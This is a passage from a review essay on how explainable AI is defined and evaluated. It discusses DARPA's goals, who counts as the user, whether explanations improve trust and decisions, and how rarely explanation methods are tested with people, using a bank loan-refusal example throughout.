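| Trustworthiness | give assurance that the model will act as intended | 9 |
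| Interactivity | let users interact with the model and adjust it | 8 |
| Causality | suggest causal relationships that researchers could test | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | reveal whether the model has stored private information | 1 |

Trust is much less common in this table than DARPA's wording would suggest. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also note this, but report that several authors regard trustworthiness as the primary aim. The figure for informativeness is less surprising, because almost any explanation gives people information.

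Their own definition begins "Given an audience" and requires an explainable AI to make its workings clear to that audience. The bank's scoring formula could therefore be explainable AI for an analyst but not for an applicant who can't read it. They criticise Gunning for naming too few goals, but their definition includes none of their own nine. They say it implicitly assumes clarity will serve further purposes, such as making the model's output more trustworthy to the audience. Their approach is closer to DARPA's practice than their criticism suggests, since both define explainable AI by what a system provides and list its intended benefits separately.

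| Source | What "explainable AI" names | Stated aim or effect |
|---|---|---|
| van Lent and colleagues | a feature of a training game | users can follow how their orders led to the soldiers' behaviour |
| DARPA's call | a funding programme | understanding, appropriate trust and effective management |
| DARPA's definition, in Gunning and Aha | systems with three abilities | users know how a system will behave |
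| Adadi and Berrada, as cited by Zhang and colleagues | an initiative or effort | transparency and understanding |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | an AI that gives details or reasons | clarity for a given audience |

The table also helps explain why the keyword study found more goal words in definitions of XAI than in definitions of explanation. Some of the XAI definitions describe a programme or a field.

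### Whether goals belong in the definition

The case for leaving goals out of the definition runs as follows:

1. People can trust a system without understanding it.
2. They can also achieve many of the goals of explainable AI by means other than explanation.
3. So achieving a goal doesn't show that anyone has explained anything.
4. If a definition requires a system to achieve the goals, then a system that fails to achieve them isn't explainable AI.
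5. No study could then find that explainable AI fails to achieve its goals, because the failures wouldn't count as explainable AI.
6. Researchers need to be able to find this out, so the definition should leave the goals out.

People can trust a system without being able to explain it, as most airline passengers trust an autopilot. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that a trustworthy model need not be explainable, and they doubt that inducing trust is enough to make a model explainable. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) go further and call building trust a questionable goal for explanation techniques.

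Testing supports the second premise. If independent experts checked the bank's model against 10,000 past loans and published its error rate, an applicant would have a good reason to trust or distrust it, and might learn more about its reliability than from a letter explaining her own refusal. In another example, from DARPA's programme, Turek reports that letting people give a self-driving car advice as written rules increased their trust significantly beyond what explanations alone achieved. But testing can't achieve every goal. The applicant couldn't learn from an error rate which figure in her application to contest.

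Defining a sleeping pill as a pill that makes people sleep would cause problems like those in the fourth and fifth premises. No trial could then show that sleeping pills don't work, only that a particular pill wasn't a sleeping pill. A company could also call its product a sleeping pill before anyone had tested it, and buyers would assume that it worked.

The argument is strongest against the short wording quoted by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, which defines XAI as techniques that enable people to understand, trust and manage AI. Under that wording, a thorough testing method might count as XAI if it also used machine learning. The longer sentence in DARPA's call avoids this problem because it requires explainable models and explanation techniques as well as the goals. This answers the third premise but not the fourth, because a method that produced explanations but failed to create appropriate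 trust would still fall outside the definition.

A definition by intention also avoids the fourth premise. Adadi and Berrada's "effort" to improve understanding includes efforts that don't work, just as medicine includes treatments that fail. So the argument succeeds against definitions that require a goal to be achieved, but not against those that only mention one.

The opposing view is that people can judge explanations only against a purpose. A complete list of a model's weights may be excellent for an engineer looking for a bug but useless to a loan applicant, and the list itself doesn't determine whose needs matter. Freiesleben and König complain that researchers still propose many techniques without clarifying their purpose, and promote them with attractive heat maps or benchmarks that only seem relevant. *Position* calls for definitions that reflect what an explanation is for, such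 as debugging, auditing, scientific insight or decision support.

This is right about evaluation, but it does not follow that every definition needs a goal. An explanation can fail its purpose and still be an explanation. A study can define its explanations by their content, state what they are for, and then test whether they serve that purpose. DARPA's four experimental conditions worked this way.

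Researchers should probably define explainable AI as a field by its aims, and an explainable system by criteria that someone can check before knowing whether users will benefit. Without shared aims, it would be hard to say why work on heat maps, decision trees and written explanations belongs together. A bank buying software also needs a definition of a system that it can check in this way.

### Whether explanations achieve the goals

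The evidence on DARPA's three goals is incomplete, and explanations seem to help only under some conditions.

One of the more informative results on understanding comes from a collaboration between the Rutgers team and GE Healthcare. Their system classified chest images for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and explained its decisions by showing similar examples. Turek reports that radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. This suggests they had learned something about how the algorithm behaved, perhaps including some of its mistakes. It doesn't show that they made better diagnoses, which is a separate goal.

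Trust is harder to assess because more of it isn't always better. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are correct. Without explanations, the officer accepts all of them and makes 80 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer accepts 75 of the correct recommendations and only 5 of the 20 wrong ones. The officer overrules the other 15 wrong ones, and so makes 75 + 15 = 90 correct decisions. A researcher who measured trust by the acceptance rate, which fell from 100% to 80%, would conclude that the explanations had failed, even though the officer's trust had become more appropriate.

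One lesson Turek lists from the user studies is that explanations are more helpful when an AI is wrong, which fits this example. Another is that users prefer systems that explain their decisions. This is weaker evidence, because people may prefer an explanation that makes them overconfident.

Turek reports that explanations improve people's decisions only when the task is hard enough that they need help, and that the mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make their decisions worse. Both findings are plausible. For example, a clerk who can already see that an application lacks a signature gains nothing from a chart of influential features and loses time reading it. But Turek's slides include no effect sizes, and they come from the programme that funded the research.

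In a broader review, *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the links between explanations and outcomes as unresolved. They analysed the 107 experimental user studies mentioned earlier, selecting 74 from 853 search results across 20 leading outlets and finding another 33 by following citations. They arranged the findings as a chain of four steps: the explanation, the user's perceptions, the user's response, and consequences such as fewer errors or better decisions.

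A study of one link in the chain can appear to support claims about later links. An experiment might find that a heat map makes a system seem more transparent, which is a perception. Someone could then assume that people will rely on the system more wisely, which is a response, and make better decisions, which is a consequence. Each step needs its own evidence. Reinhard and colleagues list long-term effects among the topics that still need study. Their search favoured leading journals and conferences, which may prefer clear results, so the studies they found might overstate how often explanations work.

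People who use explanation methods are more positive. In *Position*'s survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 15 said the methods had helped significantly and 11 said moderately. But 15 of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The paper warns that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and cites earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. These answers are good evidence that people value the methods, but they do not reliably show that the methods improve people's decisions.

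### What researchers do in practice

Researchers do not seem to test often for understanding, trust and management, which suggests that these may not be the field's working goals. *Position* analysed 617 conference papers and found that 77% proposed new explanation methods and 17% proposed new ways to evaluate them. Papers evaluated faithfulness far more often than any other property, with 56% claiming to evaluate it, while few ran studies with users.

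Faithfulness concerns an explanation's content, so the researchers in this sample mostly check content, even though definitions of explainable AI emphasise goals more than definitions of explanation do. This may be reasonable, because an unfaithful explanation can't be relied on to help anyone, and a computer can often test faithfulness in minutes. But a faithful explanation may still be too complicated to understand or irrelevant to the decision, so testing faithfulness can't replace the other tests.

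The paper also reports that 76% of the papers demonstrated or discussed a concrete downstream impact. That figure combines papers that showed a benefit with papers that only described one, so it may be less close to the stated goals than it sounds. The most common topic was explaining models through concepts that people recognise, at 31%, followed by mechanistic interpretability at 19% and feature attribution at 18%.

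These percentages depend on the language model's answers described earlier. The researchers checked only 25 of those answers, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The conclusion that most papers propose new methods would probably hold despite errors of that size, but small differences between topics might not. The sample also covers only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three conferences that mainly reward technical contributions. The researchers acknowledge that evaluations with people are more common in human–computer interaction.

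In the survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 20 wanted to increase trust, 18 wanted to debug models, and 20 wanted to understand patterns in their data. DARPA's wording does not include this last goal, which changes what is being explained from the system to the world that the data describe. Only three respondents mentioned complying with regulations. When choosing a method, 18 considered how easy it was to implement and 16 considered its popularity, while 10 considered whether rigorous research supported it.

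Fifteen of the 34 evaluated explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge. This can catch obvious mistakes, but it favours explanations that sound plausible, even if they are wrong. If the bank's model relied on postcodes, an explanation that cited income would match a loan officer's expectations better than an accurate one would. Eight either assumed that their explanations were faithful to the model or did not evaluate whether they were, and four ran user studies.

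*Position* argues that researchers should settle what they want explanations to do before they develop many more methods. It considers the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. It replies that deep learning researchers had a clear measure of progress in how much predictions improved on shared benchmarks, while explainability research has no equivalent measure.

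The reply is persuasive, but a single benchmark would probably be a mistake for a field with so many purposes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* criticises researchers for pursuing incompatible goals under the same name. A bank may want explainable AI so that customers accept its decisions, while a customer may want it in order to contest one. A letter explaining a decision may serve one of them well and fail the other.

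## Whom the definitions mean by the user

Definitions of all three terms mention a "user" or a "human", and Zhang and colleagues complain that both words are too generic. People differ in their knowledge of AI, their jobs and what they need to find out, but the definitions rarely specify any of this. Experiments often omit such details too. Of the 121 user studies in the survey, only 34 reported participants' knowledge of AI, and 57 reported their knowledge of the subject, such as medicine or law.

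### Five people and one refusal

At least five people might want an explanation of the refused loan, and each would have a different question.

| Role | At the bank | Question | Useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | the engineer who built the model | Why does it refuse people who would have repaid? | which inputs drive the wrong refusals |
| Operator | the employee who runs it every day | Why did refusals rise this month? | how applicants have changed since training, and how that affects scores |
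| Decision-maker | the loan officer | Should I overrule this refusal? | what counted against the applicant, and what the model didn't consider |
| Person affected | the applicant | Is there a mistake, and what could I change? | the figures the bank used, and changes that would lead to approval |
| Auditor | the bank's risk team or a regulator | Is the model sound and fair? | how it treats groups of applicants, and how sensitive it is to small changes |

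*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports several of these questions from about 20 data scientists in technology and finance. One wondered whether a model with 60 inputs would work as well with five. Others worried that their data would drift until the people a model was used on no longer resembled those in its training data. Financial firms also had to pass internal audits, where an unexpectedly large change in output after a small change in input can reveal an unstable model.

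An explanation that suits one role can be useless in another. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) point out that it is futile to tell a loan applicant she would have received the loan if she were ten years younger. The same explanation would be useful to an auditor looking for age discrimination.

The term "end user" refers to different people in different papers. In *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), end users are the recipients of a system's decisions, here the applicant. For the doctors and teachers in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026), the user is the person who works with the system and makes the decision, here the loan officer. A case study from the European Central Bank, *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (2021), includes both, because its end users are people who use the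 results or are affected by them. It has a separate role for whoever decides whether to adopt a model, so "decision-maker" is ambiguous too.

Older lists of roles don't always distinguish between kinds of user. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025), which compares software providers with dairy farmers, cites Preece and colleagues' division into developers, theorists, ethicists and users. Under that division, a loan officer and a loan applicant would probably both count as users.

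The generic word "user" may have lasted because it causes little trouble in search and recommendation, the subject of many papers in the keyword study. Someone looking for a film operates the system, decides what to watch and is affected by the choice, whereas in lending these roles belong to different people.

### Receiving, depending and taking part

A definition that mentions a user may make any of three claims:

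- **Receipt:** someone receives the explanation.
- **Dependence:** whether something is an explanation depends on that person, for example on what they can understand.
- **Participation:** the person helps to produce the explanation.

None of these follows from the others. If the bank posts the same letter to everyone and calls it an explanation whether or not anyone can read it, customers receive the letter, but whether it counts as an explanation doesn't depend on them. Under Bohlender and Köhl's definition, it does depend on the people it is meant for, but they don't have to receive it. The test is whether typical members of a target group would understand the information if they processed it, so a suitable letter that the bank forgot to post would still qualify.

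*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms". This definition refers to people in general rather than to any particular reader. *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (Juneja, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation as any feature that makes a system "more understandable and clear to users". The users in this paper are people without a computing background, who receive explanations but do not help make them.

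Sokol and Flach's definition is more elaborate. They summarise it in a formula:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

Transparency here means the information that a system reveals about itself, and the vertical bar means that this information is adjusted to what the explainee already knows. The reasoning should produce understanding. The formula cannot be used to calculate anything, but it makes explicit that explainability depends on the explainee's knowledge. For example, the same scoring rule can be explainable to a bank clerk but not to a customer who has never seen a weighted sum.

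Sokol and Flach also call explainability an "interactive process", which suggests that the explainee takes part, but their formula doesn't require it. They say either the explainer or the explainee can do the reasoning. A clerk can follow a small decision tree without help. For a very large tree, a program could find a similar case with a different outcome and report how the two differ, and the applicant would only have to read the report.

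Other researchers more directly describe the user as a participant. In *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz quote researchers who regard an effective explanation as an interaction and "not a property of statements". They also quote Adadi and Berrada's view that explainability "can only happen through interaction between human and machine".

| Definition or view | Receipt | Dependence | Participation |
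|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and Oppenheim | no | no | no |
| Nauta and colleagues | not required | on people in general | no |
| Bohlender and Köhl | not required | on a target group | no |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | yes | on an audience | no |
| Juneja and colleagues | yes | on users without a computing background | no |
| Sokol and Flach | yes | on background knowledge | in their summary, but optional in the formula |
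| Adadi and Berrada, as quoted by Chromik and Butz | yes | not stated | yes |

"Interaction" has several meanings. Chromik and Butz reviewed 91 publications and sorted the designs in them by the kind of interaction they offered. In transmission, the system presents one finished explanation. In dialogue, people ask for more or try out different inputs. In control, people use explanations to change the model. One such tool lets them adjust a criminal-justice classifier to fit their beliefs about fairness. In experience, the explanation manages people's expectations of the system. People clearly participate only in dialogue and control.

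Users can benefit from taking part in an explanation. Suppose the bank replaces its letter with a web page where the applicant can change her figures. She expects a pay rise from $50,000 to $60,000, so she enters the higher income. Her income now contributes 0.4 × 60 = 24 points, and she needs only 10 more to reach 34. She learns that a balance of $10,000 would then be enough, rather than the $14,000 the letter advised her to save. In one study that Chromik and Butz describe, people who could freely adjust applicants' details in a university admissions system understood the system better but took longer.

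That is a good reason to design interactive explanations, but a poor reason to make interaction part of the definition. If the definition required interaction, the letter would stop being an explanation merely because the applicant couldn't reply to it. The definition would also exclude 42 of the 86 explanation designs that Zhang and colleagues counted in the papers they reviewed, because those designs were not interactive.

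### Whether a pleasing falsehood counts

One objection to definitions that depend on the user is that a letter with an invented reason would count as an explanation if applicants liked it. The risk is real. *Sensible AI* (2022) cites earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's output whether or not it was correct.

But an explanation can depend on what someone understands without depending on what they like, and the earlier prediction test can separate the two. For example, applicants might rate a false letter 4.5 out of 5 and an accurate one 3.5, but then correctly predict five of the model's next ten decisions after reading the false letter and nine after reading the accurate one. Both measures depend on the reader, but the false letter scores higher only on satisfaction.

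Sokol and Flach similarly propose that the system question people about what it has explained, as a teacher examines pupils. This also guards against the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of people to think they understand something better than they do. But correct predictions can come from shallow knowledge. Someone can know that a switch turns on a light without knowing anything about electricity. The questions therefore have to match the level of understanding the person needs.

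Separate tests can also check the explanation against the model. Nauta and colleagues distinguish correctness, which is faithfulness to the model, from coherence, which is agreement with what people already believe. They cite a finding that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird might conclude that the model recognised the bird, even if the map reveals little about the model.

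Correctness doesn't require accuracy in every detail. Sokol and Flach mention underground railway maps, which distort distances but still help passengers find their way. A map that showed a nonexistent station, however, would be incorrect.

So the objection defeats definitions based on satisfaction, but not every definition that depends on the user. In practice, researchers often fail to separate the measures. Zhang and colleagues found ten measurements of satisfaction and only two of simulatability, which is whether a person could reproduce the system's reasoning. In their sample item for simulatability, people report whether they *believe* they could provide an explanation like the system's. That measures confidence, so an explanation that is pleasing but false could score well.

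### Who receives explanations

In practice, explanations have often gone to the people who build the models. Bhatt and colleagues also interviewed about 30 people from roughly 20 organisations about how they used explanations of individual predictions. Machine-learning engineers were the most common recipients, and they mainly used the explanations to find faults. Domain experts such as loan officers were the next most common.

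Engineers received the explanations in five of the researchers' eight examples, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators received them in the other three. None went to a person affected by the decision. Even counterfactual explanations about access to Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, went to engineers.

The paper's conclusion that most explanations don't reach end users depends on who counts as an end user. Its abstract refers to end users "affected by the model", and none of the eight examples serves them. Its body defines an end user as someone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it, which includes loan officers. Three of the eight examples serve such people.

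Organisations gave practical reasons for keeping explanations internal. The explanations often conflicted with experts' judgment, sometimes because the model had learned a correlation with no causal basis. Some were slow to compute, and some could reveal private data. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find. The sample was not representative, since most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice in AI.

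Later studies suggest that this pattern has persisted, although none repeated the count. In interviews for *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), developers mostly used explanations to improve their models, while some people who used AI tools at work didn't know such explanations existed. One participant who had used heat maps on radiology images complained that a highlighted region of the lung didn't show why the system had diagnosed one condition instead of another. Developers can also be dissatisfied with current methods, as were 11 of the 15 people whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed.

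Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations for *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability*. Seven of the organisations personalised what readers saw, but even these rarely made explainability a priority, because daily operations came first. Some had useful internal tools that helped engineers discuss recommendations with the newsroom. These explanations were for editors, whereas researchers who study recommender systems usually have readers in mind.

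*Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) argues from surveys that developers are clearly a viable audience. It finds the case for end users less clear, because a system's inner workings are opaque to them whether or not it contains AI. That is a fair point, but the loan applicant can correct a wrong income figure without knowing the system's inner workings.

### What people make of an explanation

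People's backgrounds can change what they take from an explanation. Sokol and Flach report that Bell and colleagues (2022) tested models that are supposed to be easy to interpret. In that test, a drawing of a decision tree misled people without technical expertise, who thought the first question in the tree was about the most important input.

People can wrongly assume that the first question in a decision tree matters most. Suppose a bank's tree first splits applicants by whether they are over 30, then requires a balance of $14,000 from those who are and $15,000 from everyone else. Age affects the outcome only for people with balances between those two figures. A 32-year-old with $4,000 would be refused at any age, yet she might conclude from a drawing of the tree that the bank refused her because of her age. An engineer would be more likely to follow the branches and see that her balance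 decided the outcome. The drawing is equally faithful to the tree for both readers. Sokol and Flach don't report how many people made this mistake, so their result shows that background can matter, but not how much.

Developers find it hard to allow for such differences. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports an experiment in which developers designed explanations for end users such as nurses and patients. Most could use the software libraries that generate technical explanations, but the intended readers could not have understood what they produced. Enforcing a policy on explanations made the developers comply with it somewhat more often but barely improved the quality of their explanations.

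Mansi and colleagues asked nine doctors and five computer science teachers what they would do with different kinds of information. In interviews that averaged 72 minutes, each participant thought aloud while looking at a static mock-up of an AI system. The doctors had to choose a drug dose, and the teachers had to place students in courses. The researchers identified 60 kinds of action and linked them to 12 kinds of information, such as the variables a model used, the experiences of other users and ways to get help.

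| Kind of action | Example | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | trusting the system more, or thinking of another treatment | 2,190 |
| In the outside world | phoning a pharmacist | 270 |
| With the system | opening a patient's record | 200 |

Many explanations may therefore serve their purpose without prompting any visible response. If a bank counted only how often loan officers overruled the model, it would miss an officer who read the explanation, considered a reason to disagree and decided the model was right.

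The totals, however, partly reflect how finely the researchers divided each remark, since they recorded 2,660 actions in 737 quotations, more than three per quotation. They also counted a change in trust as an action, which not everyone would. Because nothing happened when participants pressed a button in the mock-up, the study recorded only what professionals said they would do.

People in the same profession also reacted differently to the same kind of information. One teacher said an accuracy figure would motivate people to use the model. Another, unsure what counted as good accuracy, looked at a figure of 95% and asked what would happen to the other 5%. A student would want to know something similar, but the researchers didn't interview any students or patients.

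### How often researchers test with people

Most papers that introduce an explanation method don't test it with people. Published estimates of the share that do range from less than one in a hundred to about one in five, largely because researchers counted differently.

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from 12 leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method and reviewed the main text of each:

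- 58% evaluated the explanations quantitatively.
- 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable.
- 22% ran a user study, and 23% of those studies involved domain experts.

Roughly 69 papers included user studies, and about 16 of these, or 5% of all the papers, involved experts. Quantitative evaluation became somewhat more common over the period, while the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

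The much lower figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. A second search narrowed these to 253 that seemed to mention testing with people. The researchers read those, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 included a test of the method with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

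This is a lower bound, because the researchers didn't check the other 18,001 papers. The second search found only papers that had a word such as "user" or "human" just before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms didn't include "study". A paper would therefore have counted as untested if its abstract mentioned only a "user study" or described "an experiment with 40 nurses".

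Suh and colleagues' figure of 0.7% could be too low by more than a factor of ten. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%, but Nauta and colleagues' figure is 22%, about 30 times as high as theirs. The two samples differ, though, since the Scopus search also caught papers that didn't introduce a method, and leading conferences may demand more evidence. Reading a random sample of 200 of the 18,254 papers would have given a better estimate. If the true share were 20%, that estimate would usually be within about six percentage points of it.

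Of the 237 relevant papers in the narrower set, 109 (46%) used the language of human testing without testing their own method on anyone. Some claimed their method was explainable by design, and others only compared its output with labels people had supplied.

A missing user study isn't always a fault. Nauta and colleagues report the argument that faithfulness can be tested by computer, and that people might even distort the result by preferring simple explanations that match their expectations. They also report the worry that testing with users too early can lead researchers to abandon a good idea. But researchers who say their explanations are understandable are making a claim about people, so they need evidence from people.

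The evidence should also come from the people the explanation is meant for. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 papers had recruited college students, and 13 didn't report how many people took part. Some studies asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable. A student's yes is weak evidence that a pilot or a doctor would agree. For a loan model, it would also matter whether the student stood in for the loan officer or the applicant.
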